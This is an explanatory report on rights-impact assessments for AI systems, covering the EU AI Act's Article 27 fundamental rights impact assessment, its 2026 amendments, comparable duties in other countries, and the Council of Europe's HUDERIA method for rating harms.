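# Rights-impact assessments for AI systems: effects on rights, delegated authority, autonomy and human oversight

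## What a rights-impact assessment is

A rights-impact assessment is a structured examination of how an AI system could affect people's rights. An organisation carries out the assessment before using the system and repeats it when the system or its use changes. The assessor describes the system, works out whom it will affect and how severely it could harm them, and proposes safeguards. The organisation then decides whether to use the system. Such assessments mostly concern software that helps to choose job candidates, grant welfare benefits, set insurance premiums or process asylum claims.

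Rights-impact assessments have different names and rules in different places. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Canadian federal departments fill in a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, offers a non-binding method called HUDERIA.

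### From a system to a decision

The assessor begins with a system, a use for it and the people whom that use will affect. According to *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects* (2026), the topics in ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard on AI impact assessment, include the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its possible misuse, the effects on affected parties, and technical information about the data and the algorithm. To assess unintended use, for example, a municipality that buys software to sort benefit claims by urgency should consider what happens if busy staff start to treat "not urgent" as a sign of a weak claim.

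*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a training module from the European civil society group ECNL, sets out the steps in a model that ECNL developed with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. An organisation considering an AI system first decides who will do the assessment, whom they will consult, and which system and setting they will examine. The assessors then write scenarios of how the system could harm someone's rights, judge how severe and how likely each one is, and choose measures against it. Next, the organisation decides whether to deploy the system given the remaining risks, and publishes a summary. Once the system is running, staff check whether the measures work and revise the assessment when circumstances change.

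Consultation with affected people continues throughout the assessment and can reveal problems that the assessors would not think of themselves. ECNL gives the example of welfare fraud detection, where migrant organisations can point out that language barriers, mismatched documents or informal housing will make honest claimants look suspicious.

A rights-impact assessment produces a rating of the risks, a list of measures, and a decision to deploy the system, change it or abandon it. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) says that an assessment must "inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". One sign that it did so is that the assessors compared the system with less intrusive options, including not using AI. The decision remains open to review. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that organisations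 track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints during use, and update the assessment after any material change in the model, the provider or the context.

### Rights, organisations and people

Human rights are the entitlements that international instruments such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognise as belonging to everyone. The EU uses the term "fundamental rights" and lists them in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The difference matters little for assessments; ECNL attributes the word "fundamental" in FRIA solely to EU usage.

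A rights-impact assessment covers many rights besides privacy. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers, gives examples from medicine and teaching. A personalised-medicine system that under-represents some groups can harm their rights to health and non-discrimination. A companion robot for schoolchildren raises questions about freedom of thought and religion, because its answers can suggest values to a child.

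The AI Act divides responsibility between two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. For example, a software firm that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and an employer that uses it on applicants is a deployer. A company that builds a tool for its own use can be both. The split matters because the provider usually knows how the system works, while the deployer knows which people it will affect.

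The applicant is an affected person, meaning someone whose rights or interests the system's output can affect. Many affected people never use the system, and some never learn that it exists.

An automated decision, in the strict sense, is one a system makes without a person judging the individual case. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts such decisions where they have legal or similarly significant effects. Far more often, a system scores, ranks or recommends, and a person signs the decision. An assessor has to examine those arrangements too, because a signature alone does not show that anyone considered the case.

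### One model, several assessments

Many products are now built around a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text) that can use other tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of such a system. When it screens CVs, EU law classes it as high-risk and its provider must meet all the resulting duties. When it summarises meeting notes, only transparency duties apply. The technology is the same in both cases, so an assessor who looked only at the model could not tell them apart.

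Nannini and colleagues argue that the rules that apply to an AI system depend on its domain, the type of external action it performs, and the people whose rights those actions affect. The same facts shape a rights-impact assessment. For example, a CV screener that works tolerably for warehouse applicants may do worse for hospital applicants, more of whom trained abroad and list qualifications that are rare in its training data.

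*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that under the AI Act, deployers can rely on an existing assessment where the case is similar, so not every new installation needs a new one. The hard part is judging which cases are similar. The product's name is a poor guide, as the hospital and the warehouse show.

### Where the method came from

The practice of assessing a project before building it comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 made federal agencies study the consequences of major projects before going ahead. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparison of impact assessments across several fields by the US research institute Data & Society, describes how broad these studies became. A single study may cover chemical pollution, damage to archaeological sites, traffic, public health and lost habitat. Assessors typically compare a project's effects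 with those of alternatives, including building nothing. The "no AI" option in a rights-impact assessment has the same role.

Privacy impact assessments have existed since the mid-1990s (Mantelero, 2024, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*). US federal agencies carry them out when they launch or change a process that handles personal information. Data & Society describes them as largely a cataloguing exercise, in which staff list how the agency collects, handles and protects the data and check the list against the law.

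The link to human rights came through business. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) gave the United Nations a framework for what companies owe to the people their operations affect. Principle 15, which Shift's *Pillar 2* page reproduces, calls on companies to run a due diligence process in which they identify their effects on human rights, prevent or mitigate them, and account for how they did so. It also calls for ways to remedy the harm they cause. The principles do not bind companies as a statute would, but they shifted attention to the people who hold the rights. A human rights impact assessment examines how a company's conduct affects those people, separately from legal or commercial risk to the company.

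Article 35 of the EU's GDPR, which has applied since 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk processing of personal data. Proposals specific to algorithms appeared at about the same time. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, published a framework for public agencies, and *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) traces the framework's inspiration to environmental impact statements. Canada then made the idea an administrative duty with its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The reference list of *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) dates the AI Now framework to April 2018 and the Canadian government's questionnaire to May 2019, about a year later. The AI Act and HUDERIA followed in 2024.

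An environmental assessment goes to a permitting agency, an outside body with power over the project. AI assessments modelled on it can lack such a body. Data & Society adopts a definition of accountability in which whoever acts must explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. A company that voluntarily audits its own system is not accountable under that definition, however good the audit, because it is both the actor and the forum. Many AI assessments are self-assessments, and they have the same problem unless someone outside the organisation can read the result and act on it.

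### DPIAs, bias audits and model evaluations

The DPIA is the most similar assessment, and on paper the two differ little, since the GDPR refers to risks to people's rights and freedoms in general. But the duty to carry out a DPIA arises only where an organisation processes personal data, and in practice DPIAs have focused mainly on privacy. *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments*, which proposes a four-phase method, finds that the official guidance has dealt largely with data protection and left other rights less developed. Staff in a benefits office, for example, can collect a family's data lawfully, store it securely, and still cut off the family's income by mistake.

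Interviews by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) support this. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA spoke to providers and deployers of AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that none of those with potentially high-risk systems assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risk, and some also tested for bias. The AI Act's assessment duties did not yet apply, so the finding cannot be used to judge compliance with them.

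A bias audit is narrower still, comparing a system's results across groups. *Designing for Ethical AI* explains, for example, that the measure of adverse impact in US employment law is the selection rate. If a screening tool advances 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the auditor will find the gap. But the auditor could pass a tool that wrongly rejects men and women equally often and gives none of them a reason or a chance to appeal.

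Data & Society uses the term "specification dilemma" for the underlying difficulty that algorithmic systems can do harm both when they fail and when they work as intended. A false match by a facial recognition system can lead to a wrongful arrest, and better accuracy reduces that danger. But even a system that never made a mistake could frighten people away from a demonstration, and measuring its error rate would not reveal that harm.

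Model safety evaluations, by contrast, examine the model itself, often before anyone knows all the uses it will have. The AI Act requires model evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Nannini and colleagues stress that these duties are independent of those that apply to systems other companies build with the model. The results still matter to those companies, which have to obtain the model's documentation and take its known limitations into account. Mantelero's 2024 article likewise treats performance metrics as an input to the rights-impact assessment. A low rate of false statements in testing is useful to know, but it does not show how a false statement would affect a welfare claimant who received one.

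### Authority, autonomy and oversight

People call a system "automated" when it decides something, when it works alone for a long time, or when nobody is in a position to stop it. These properties can come apart, and an assessor needs to establish each one separately:

- **Delegated authority** concerns what the system may decide: the decisions or actions that an organisation lets it make or shape, and their effect on people.
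- **Autonomy** concerns how independently it acts: how far it proceeds without human input between receiving a task and producing an effect.
- **Human oversight** concerns who can correct it: the arrangements by which people understand, monitor, override or stop the system.

Suppose a benefits office programs its computers to reject every claim from a household with savings above a fixed limit. The rule has a great deal of authority, because a family can lose its income without any official having opened the file. The rule has little autonomy, even though no human intervenes between the claim and the rejection, because the software compares two numbers in the same way every time and an official could predict each result by hand.

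A rule this simple may not count as AI under the AI Act, whose definition depends on a system's capacity to infer its outputs. FRA wants authorities to read the definition broadly, arguing that less complex systems can still have a profound impact on rights in high-risk areas.

Suppose a ministry asks an AI agent to find out how other countries set their savings limits. An agent pursues a goal through a series of actions. Over five hours, this one breaks the task into parts, searches databases and the web, changes its plan according to what it finds, and drafts a memo. It has considerable autonomy, since nobody chose its steps or could have listed them beforehand. But it has little authority, because a civil servant reads the draft and no claimant gains or loses anything until somebody acts on it.

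That last condition can fail. Nannini and colleagues place research agents at the lower end of risk unless their output feeds into high-risk decisions, as a memo about one named claimant might. FRA describes a comparable case in asylum procedures, where software assesses an applicant's language to help establish the country of origin. If the software is wrong and the official does not correct it, the applicant's right to asylum is at risk, even though a provider may class the task as merely preparatory. An agent's permissions can also give it authority. An agent that can send email as well as read it can affect people before anyone has seen the memo.

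A system's authority and autonomy don't tell us who can correct a mistake. Suppose a clerk types an extra zero into a family's savings. If the family can reach an official who can restore the payment that week, the rule keeps its authority but the office has some oversight of it. If the family can only go to court, the error may stand for months. At the ministry, the civil servant is free to reject the memo but can see only what the agent included. To find out which countries it left out, and why, someone would need a record of the five hours and enough time to read it.

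## Who must carry one out, and what it must contain

In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act determines which organisations must work through such questions before they use a system on people. The duty has not begun, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation also rewrote two of the article's five paragraphs. The *Article 27* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the amended text followed by the old wording.

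### Which systems and which deployers

The system must be high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The law firm Arthur Cox lists its areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. Under essential services, for example, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits or healthcare, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim what they have granted. If a provider concludes under Article 6(3) that its system poses no significant risk despite falling in a listed area, the deployer does not have to do a FRIA.

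Article 27 does not cover all high-risk systems. It exempts those for critical infrastructure, such as software that helps to run an electricity grid. It also covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III, not those that are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or parts of them. A public hospital therefore does not have to carry out a FRIA for scan-reading software that is high-risk only as a medical device, although a wrong reading could kill a patient.

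Bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services must carry out an assessment for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. Any other deployer must do so only if it uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank must therefore assess a system that scores loan applicants, but not one that only flags suspicious transactions.

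The article does not define "private entities providing public services". The European Commission's *Recital 96* page, which reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble, links them to tasks in the public interest, such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private school or a charity running a care home seems to be covered. A commercial landlord is a harder case, because housing is on the list but letting a flat at the market rate is not obviously a public service. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so cases like the landlord's will stay uncertain until an authority or a court rules on them.

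Under these rules, whether a system needs a FRIA can depend on who buys it. Suppose a city council, a private hospital and a supermarket chain all buy the same CV screener. The council must carry out a FRIA. On a literal reading, the hospital must too, because the article covers it as a provider of public services and does not limit the duty to systems that serve patients. The supermarket chain does not have to, even if it screens more applicants than the other two combined. The Act's other rules on high-risk systems still protect its applicants, but nobody has to assess in advance how the chain's use of the screener could affect their rights.

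### The six elements

Article 27(1) lists six things the assessment must contain, lettered (a) to (f). To illustrate them, suppose a city's benefits office buys software that scores housing-benefit claims by how likely the claimant is to be ineligible. Claims that score above a threshold go to an investigator, and the office pays nothing on them until the investigator has finished.

Element (a) is a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system in line with its intended purpose. The office would have to explain where it uses the score in handling a claim and what happens as a result, including the delay in payment, which the software's technical documentation may never mention. The provider sets the intended purpose, and the Act's definition covers sales materials as well as the instructions for use. If the brochure promised help in "prioritising reviews" and the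 office instead rejects high-scoring claims outright, the office is using the system outside its intended purpose. Element (a) does not expressly cover such uses, so an assessor who keeps strictly to the wording could omit misuse, which the international standard on impact assessment includes.

Under (b), the deployer states how long and how often it intends to use the system. This determines how many people the system's errors affect. If the software wrongly flags 2% of honest claims, it delays six payments in a pilot on 300 such claims, and 1,200 a year when it handles 60,000 of them annually.

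Element (c) covers the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect "in the specific context". These include claimants and their children, since the whole household can lose its home if a payment is delayed. Because the list must fit the specific context, the office cannot copy a generic one from the provider. If many of the city's tenants work irregular hours and the software treats an unstable income as suspicious, the assessor has to identify those tenants as an affected group.

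The office then sets out, under (d), the specific risks of harm to the groups it has identified, taking into account what the provider has told it about the system. It therefore depends on the provider's honesty and diligence. A provider that never tested the software on people with irregular incomes cannot warn the office about its errors on them. The office's own knowledge also counts. The preamble to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces next to the original article, describes deployers as best placed to notice risks that the developers did not foresee. Neither the article nor the preamble gives a scale for rating these risks.

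Element (e) is a description of how the deployer implements human oversight according to the instructions for use. Article 14, which is addressed to providers and covers the design of their systems, sets out what oversight has to achieve. For the FRIA, the office might write that an investigator reviews every flagged claim and can release the payment. That would meet the requirement as worded. The FRIA would not have to include how many claims each investigator handles in a day or how often investigators disagree with the score.

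The last element, (f), covers the measures the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. The office could name a manager who can suspend the software, and could give claimants a telephone number to call about disputed delays. The wording concerns what happens after harm has begun. The preamble brings in prevention by presenting oversight and complaint handling as ways of mitigating risk. It is odd that a duty to assess in advance gives so little room to changing the system or choosing a different one.

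Three of the steps in ECNL's model, described in the previous section, have no counterpart among the six elements. Article 27 does not require the deployer to compare the system with less intrusive options, to abandon the project if the risk exceeds a set level, or to consult anyone. According to the preamble, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, such as representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The benefits office could predict that its software will delay hundreds of honest claims, write this down under (d), describe a complaints line under (f), and still have a complete FRIA. Article 27 by itself does not forbid the use, though other law may, above all the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the rules against discrimination.

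### Timing, updates and notification

The duty applies to the first use of the system, and the deployer must finish the assessment before then. In similar cases, the deployer may reuse an existing assessment, including one the provider carried out. This saves small public bodies a good deal of work, but it fits poorly with the reason for placing the duty on deployers. Although a provider's assessment can describe the software's known errors, it can hardly describe how one city's investigators work.

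A deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or gone out of date. Article 27 sets no fixed interval for review, so the update depends on the deployer noticing the change. A deployer would probably notice a new version of the software, but an office that does not count releases could easily miss a gradual change in practice, such as investigators releasing fewer flagged claims because their caseload has grown.

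After the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market, and submit a completed questionnaire with the results. The deployer may be exempt from notifying if that authority has allowed the system into use under Article 46(1), which permits exceptional authorisations for reasons such as public security. The deployer does not need the authority's approval under Article 27, which sets no waiting period and does not require the authority to read the submission or reply. The GDPR is stricter on this point. Article 36 requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before it begins any processing that its DPIA shows would remain high-risk.

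Other public bodies can also obtain the assessment. Article 77, as amended in July 2026, lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, obtain documents created under the Act when they need them for their work. They send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay and, if necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer. An equality body investigating complaints about the benefits office could read the whole FRIA this way. Such a body comes closer than the notification alone to what Data & Society calls a forum, to which the deployer must answer, though it first needs a reason to request the documents.

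### What becomes public

The public sees less than the authorities do. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, the only deployers that must register in the EU database of high-risk systems are public authorities, EU institutions and bodies, and those acting on their behalf. They must register before they start using the system. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what the entry contains: the names and contact details of the deployer and the person who submitted the information, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of the FRIA's findings and, where there is one, a summary of the DPIA.

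Banks and insurers don't have to register their use of a system, so the database contains nothing from their assessments. Law enforcement, migration, asylum and border authorities register in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access, and their entries omit both summaries. People often have the least power to challenge decisions in these areas, where authorities also have the strongest grounds for secrecy. The table shows how the rules apply to some typical deployers.

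| Deployer and use | FRIA required? | Notification to the authority? | Findings in the public database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City benefits office scoring claims | Yes | Yes | Summary only |
| Border authority assessing asylum applications | Yes | Yes | No; restricted entry without a summary |
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private hospital screening job applicants | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes | No, unless it acts for a public authority |
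| Supermarket chain screening job applicants | No | No | No |
| Public hospital using scan-reading software that is high-risk only as a medical device | No | No | No |

A loan applicant the bank turns down may still learn that an AI system was involved. The preamble that Mishcon de Reya reproduces calls on deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, and to mention the right to an explanation. This information lets the applicant question the refusal, but it doesn't show which risks the bank had foreseen for people like them.

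### What changed in July 2026

Under Article 113 of the Act, the main rules for Annex III systems, including Article 27, have been postponed to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union says in the preamble to the amending law that it delayed the rules because technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up national authorities.

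The treatment of older systems may matter more than the sixteen-month delay. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The benefits office could therefore start using its software in November 2027 and not have to complete a FRIA until the summer of 2030. A bank that puts a credit-scoring system into service in the same month might never have to complete one, as long as the design does not change significantly.

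The exception may extend further. According to the amending law's preamble, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market, and later units of the same type can then go into service without additional obligations. The passage is mainly about providers and certification. If it also exempts deployers from Article 27, a bank could buy an established product in 2029, use it on its customers for the first time and owe no assessment. That reading fits badly with a duty that attaches to the deployer's first use, and an authority might well reject it.

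The rewritten paragraph 4 covers organisations that have already done a DPIA. Under the old wording, if the DPIA already met any of Article 27's obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it, which left the relationship between the two documents vague. The deployer may now cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA. The amended paragraph 5 requires the official questionnaire to leave room for either where relevant.

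Even after the change, an organisation that has done a DPIA must still carry out a FRIA, and it can reuse the DPIA only for obligations that the DPIA already meets. The benefits office could probably reuse the description of the claims process and the list of affected groups with little editing. The risk analysis is less suitable for reuse because most DPIAs focus narrowly on privacy, but FRA's interviews suggest that many organisations will be tempted to copy it anyway.

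Some practitioners had already combined the DPIA and the FRIA in one document. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, begins with a single description of the project, the personal data, the AI system and the parties involved. The assessor then works out separately whether the law requires each assessment. The shared description avoids duplicate work, and the separate legal tests make staff less likely to treat one assessment as a substitute for the other.

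### The Commission's draft questionnaire

On 16 November 2026 the Commission opened its draft of the official questionnaire to public comment until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office wrote the draft with input from FRA. An accompanying explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers must do an assessment, when they must do it, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The Commission also invited organisations that will have to carry out FRIAs to try the template on one of their own systems. They had until 4 December to volunteer, and if too many did, the AI Office could select among them to balance sectors, sizes and member states.

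Article 27 describes the template as a way to simplify compliance. Deployers must submit the completed template with their notification, so once the Commission adopts it, its questions will largely determine what a FRIA contains in practice. The Commission plans to offer an online version on its information platform for the AI Act.

The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), according to the announcement, which does not reproduce the individual questions. In that structure, point (e) is devoted to human oversight, but no point is devoted to delegated authority or autonomy. A deployer can describe what the system decides and how many steps it takes without human input as part of the process under (a), but only a specific question would make every deployer do so. This matters most for AI agents. An office could truthfully report that it uses an agent "to support the processing of claims"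 without disclosing that the agent also writes to claimants and closes files when they fail to answer. Respondents can still influence whether the final questions cover such facts.

Until the Commission adopts a final version, deployers can use unofficial guidance. The ECNL guide is specifically for public authorities and includes its own questionnaire, to which the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch contributed. Mantelero's advice note for EU-funded researchers carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. Using either one does not guarantee that an authority will accept the result, and deployers will probably have to transfer their answers to the official form later.

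### Duties outside the EU

Other governments have made different choices about who must assess AI systems and for what purpose. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency has adopted regulations on risk assessments and automated decision-making technology. Colorado passed a general law on high-risk AI, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024. South Korea's AI Basic Act includes a provision on effects on fundamental rights, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes an assessment tool for federal bodies. Canada's directive ties human involvement to a score and is different enough to be covered separately.

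| Duty | Who is bound | Trigger | Required content | Oversight rule | Publication | Legal status (outside the EU, as at the end of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | First use of a covered Annex III system | Process, duration and frequency, affected groups, risks, oversight, response to harm | Describe how oversight works in practice | Summary, for most public authorities only | In December 2026: adopted and amended; applies from 2 December 2027 |
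| US, M-25-21 | Federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Purpose and benefits, data quality, possible effects, costs, independent review | Human oversight and accountability suited to the use; staff training; route of appeal | Inventories of AI uses and summaries of waivers | In force; minimum practices due by April 2026 |
| California, privacy regulations | Businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law | Certain risky processing, including automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring or lending | Purpose, data, benefits, harm to consumers' privacy, safeguards | No general duty of human review; a human appeal can replace the right to opt out in some cases | None; businesses report to the agency | Adopted; in effect from January 2026, with automated-decision duties from January 2027 |
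| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Deployers of high-risk AI, with exceptions for some small ones | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Purpose, discrimination risks, data, performance, monitoring | Appeal with human review where technically feasible | General statement on the deployer's website | Enacted; start postponed to 30 June 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that offer products or services using high-impact AI | Supply of such a product or service | Effects on fundamental rights; details left to a decree | Human management and supervision of high-impact AI | No duty in the Act to publish the assessment | Enacted; applies from 22 January 2026 |
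| Australia, federal assessment tool | Federal government agencies | Uses that meet criteria in the government's AI policy | Purpose, benefits and risks, following the national AI ethics principles | Questions on accountability and human oversight | General transparency statement by each agency | Policy, not statute; revised version in effect from December 2025, with staged duties |

Colorado's law was the least settled. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start so that they could revise it in their 2026 session. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to what applies there now.

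The supermarket chain from the earlier example would have a duty in California that it does not have under Article 27, because the Californian rules cover hiring by private businesses. But California's assessment focuses on harm to consumers' privacy, and Colorado's 2024 text focuses on discrimination. Article 27 binds far fewer private organisations but requires them to consider fundamental rights in general. South Korea's provision also refers to fundamental rights, but it only requires businesses to endeavour to carry out the assessment, which leaves open what happens to a business that makes little effort.

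The federal duties in the United States and Australia rest on executive policy, which a government can revise quickly without the legislature's approval. These duties apply only to public bodies, so they do not help a person refused a loan by a private lender.

### Too narrow or too burdensome

CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, argues in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) that the EU's duty is too weak. It considers Article 27 a step towards rights-based AI governance but criticises its "limited scope" and "minimal procedural safeguards". It wants active participation in the assessments and effective transparency mechanisms for overseeing and enforcing them.

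The text of Article 27 supports much of this. It excludes most private employers, although employment is one of the Annex III areas. Consultation is voluntary, and the findings of banks and insurers are not made public. FRA is also concerned that the Act's broad definitions of AI systems and of high-risk AI could create loopholes. If a provider uses a loophole to keep its product out of the high-risk class, no deployer of that product has to carry out a FRIA.

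On the other side, more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, published by IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals. The main complaint was that companies had to prepare without guidance or standards as the deadline approached. EU legislators largely accepted it. In the preamble to the July amendments, the European Union describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and warns that keeping the original date would have significantly and unjustifiably raised implementation costs.

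This complaint was about the high-risk rules in general, most of which apply to providers, and it is weaker as a criticism of Article 27. A benefits office does not need a technical standard to describe how it handles claims or to work out which families a delay would hurt. It does need information from the provider, whose own duties now also start later. The businesses' concern about timing was still reasonable for Article 27, because the original timetable would have required deployers to submit a completed questionnaire to the authorities from August 2026, and the Commission opened a draft of that questionnaire for comment three and a half months after that date.

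In an FRA press release, the agency's director, Sirpa Rautio, calls assessment "good practice and good for business" because it builds trust and gives companies legal certainty. She welcomes simpler regulation, but not at the expense of fundamental rights. FRA finished the report behind her remarks before the Commission proposed the amendments, so her remarks are not a judgement on those amendments.

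The two sides' arguments only partly address each other. The businesses objected mainly to preparing without guidance, and a final template would remove much of that objection for deployers. CECU's objection about scope would remain. Extending the duty to all private employers that use high-risk hiring tools would answer part of it, but would place a real burden on small firms, few of which employ anyone who could write such an assessment. These firms could rely on the provider's assessment, as Article 27 already allows in similar cases. But an employer that files it without adding anything about its own applicants would formally meet the duty while learning very little about how the tool will affect them.

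## How effects on rights are identified and rated

Article 27 requires deployers to list the specific risks to each affected group, but it contains no scale for rating them. Two public bodies have published methods that help. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA is a general process that organisations can adapt to any AI system. The Catalan data protection authority has a model with fixed rating scales, and its developers tried the model on four real projects.

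HUDERIA has four elements: a context-based risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) explains each element and adds checklists and examples for the context-based risk analysis. Organisations may change the order of the elements or use only some of them.

### Context and the decision to build

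Assessors begin by describing the system's purpose, data and setting, and how far people intervene in its work. They then look for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm without necessarily causing it. These factors can come from the field in which the organisation will use the system, from the system's design or from how staff will run it.

The benefits office from the previous section, whose software flags claims for investigation, would probably find all three kinds. The city may have a history of suspecting claimants from certain districts. The developers may have trained the software on past investigations, which reflect whom investigators chose to look at. And the investigators may already have more files than they can read.

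With the risk factors in view, the assessors map the system's possible effects on particular rights, noting how close it comes to a decision about someone, and make a first rough rating. They also consider whether the organisation should build or use the system at all. The Council of Europe suggests six "zero questions" for this purpose:

- Is AI suited to the problem, or would existing tools and procedures solve it with less risk?
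- How far will the system meet the organisation's needs?
- Will its effects be fair across the groups it touches?
- Are the available data good and representative enough?
- Does the organisation have the staff and money to keep the risks under control?
- How could people misuse the system, including for purposes nobody intended?

For the benefits office, the first question might be enough to decide whether to use the software. If a clerk could find most ineligible claims by checking them against tax records, the few additional cases the software catches would have to justify its extra risk.

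The assessors use the answers in judging whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks. They also consider whether its use is compatible with human rights at all, and if they conclude that it isn't, the project can end there.

The next step is triage. If the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, or would affect them only insignificantly, the organisation can skip the remaining elements, which saves paperwork for harmless systems. If the possible effects are serious, it continues. But the Council of Europe sets no threshold and leaves the method to the authorities or the project team, so a team in a hurry can end its own assessment here by rating the effects as insignificant.

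### Asking the people affected

In the second element, the assessors involve people the system could affect. They identify which groups face the greatest risk and have the least influence over the design, decide what to learn from them, and choose a consultation method that suits their circumstances. For example, an online survey would be a poor choice for claimants without an internet connection.

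The Council of Europe suggests that assessors also ask how their own education, income and place in the organisation affect what they notice. For example, officials with a monthly salary may regard a three-week delay in payment as an inconvenience, but a claimant could tell them how soon the landlord would send a first warning about unpaid rent.

Engagement is optional in HUDERIA, as it is under Article 27. HUDERIA also gives less guidance on engagement than on any other element, because the Council of Europe had not yet written the detailed questions and examples when it published the combined edition in April 2026.

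### Severity and probability

The third element is the full risk and impact assessment. Assessors first work out how each harm could happen. At the benefits office, for example, the software might flag an honest claim, so the payment stops, the rent goes unpaid and the landlord starts eviction proceedings. Writing out the sequence shows where someone could interrupt it. The assessors then judge four variables for each possible harm.

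Scale is the seriousness of the harm, which can differ between people. For example, a late payment is a nuisance to a claimant who has savings, but a claimant without savings could lose their home.

Scope covers how many people the harm reaches, how long it lasts, and what share of a group it affects (exposure). For example, the Council of Europe mentions people of low socio-economic status, who may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. Assessors also look for effects that build up over time or in combination with other systems. A claimant whom the housing software flags may have a harder time if the child benefit office uses similar software.

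Reversibility is the extent to which people can return to their earlier position, and it depends partly on how much effort that takes. The office can pay arrears in a day, but it can't easily put a family back into a flat that the landlord has since let to someone else.

Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. The fourth variable, probability, is the likelihood that the harm will occur. Assessors estimate it from data when available, and otherwise from judgement and knowledge of the setting.

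### Grave harm to a few, slight harm to many

To compare harms, assessors usually have to combine the four variables into one rating. The Council of Europe does not prescribe a formula, but it suggests that any formula account for both grave effects on few people and slight effects on many.

Its examples of systems with different reach range from a chatbot that a local charity of 60 employees uses to inform survivors of domestic violence about their legal rights and about shelters, to a government identity platform that controls access to social protection for more than 50 million people. If the chatbot directs one woman to a shelter that has closed, she could lose her life. If the identity platform makes every user repeat a face scan, nobody suffers much, but the state collects another 50 million images.

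A simple formula can hide both problems. Suppose an assessor rates seriousness and reach from 1 to 4 and multiplies them. The chatbot's error scores 4 for seriousness and 1 for reach, and the repeated scan scores 1 and 4, so both get a total of 4. A moderate harm to a moderate number of people, rated 2 and 2, gets the same total. If the organisation acts only on totals of 6 or more, it will ignore all three.

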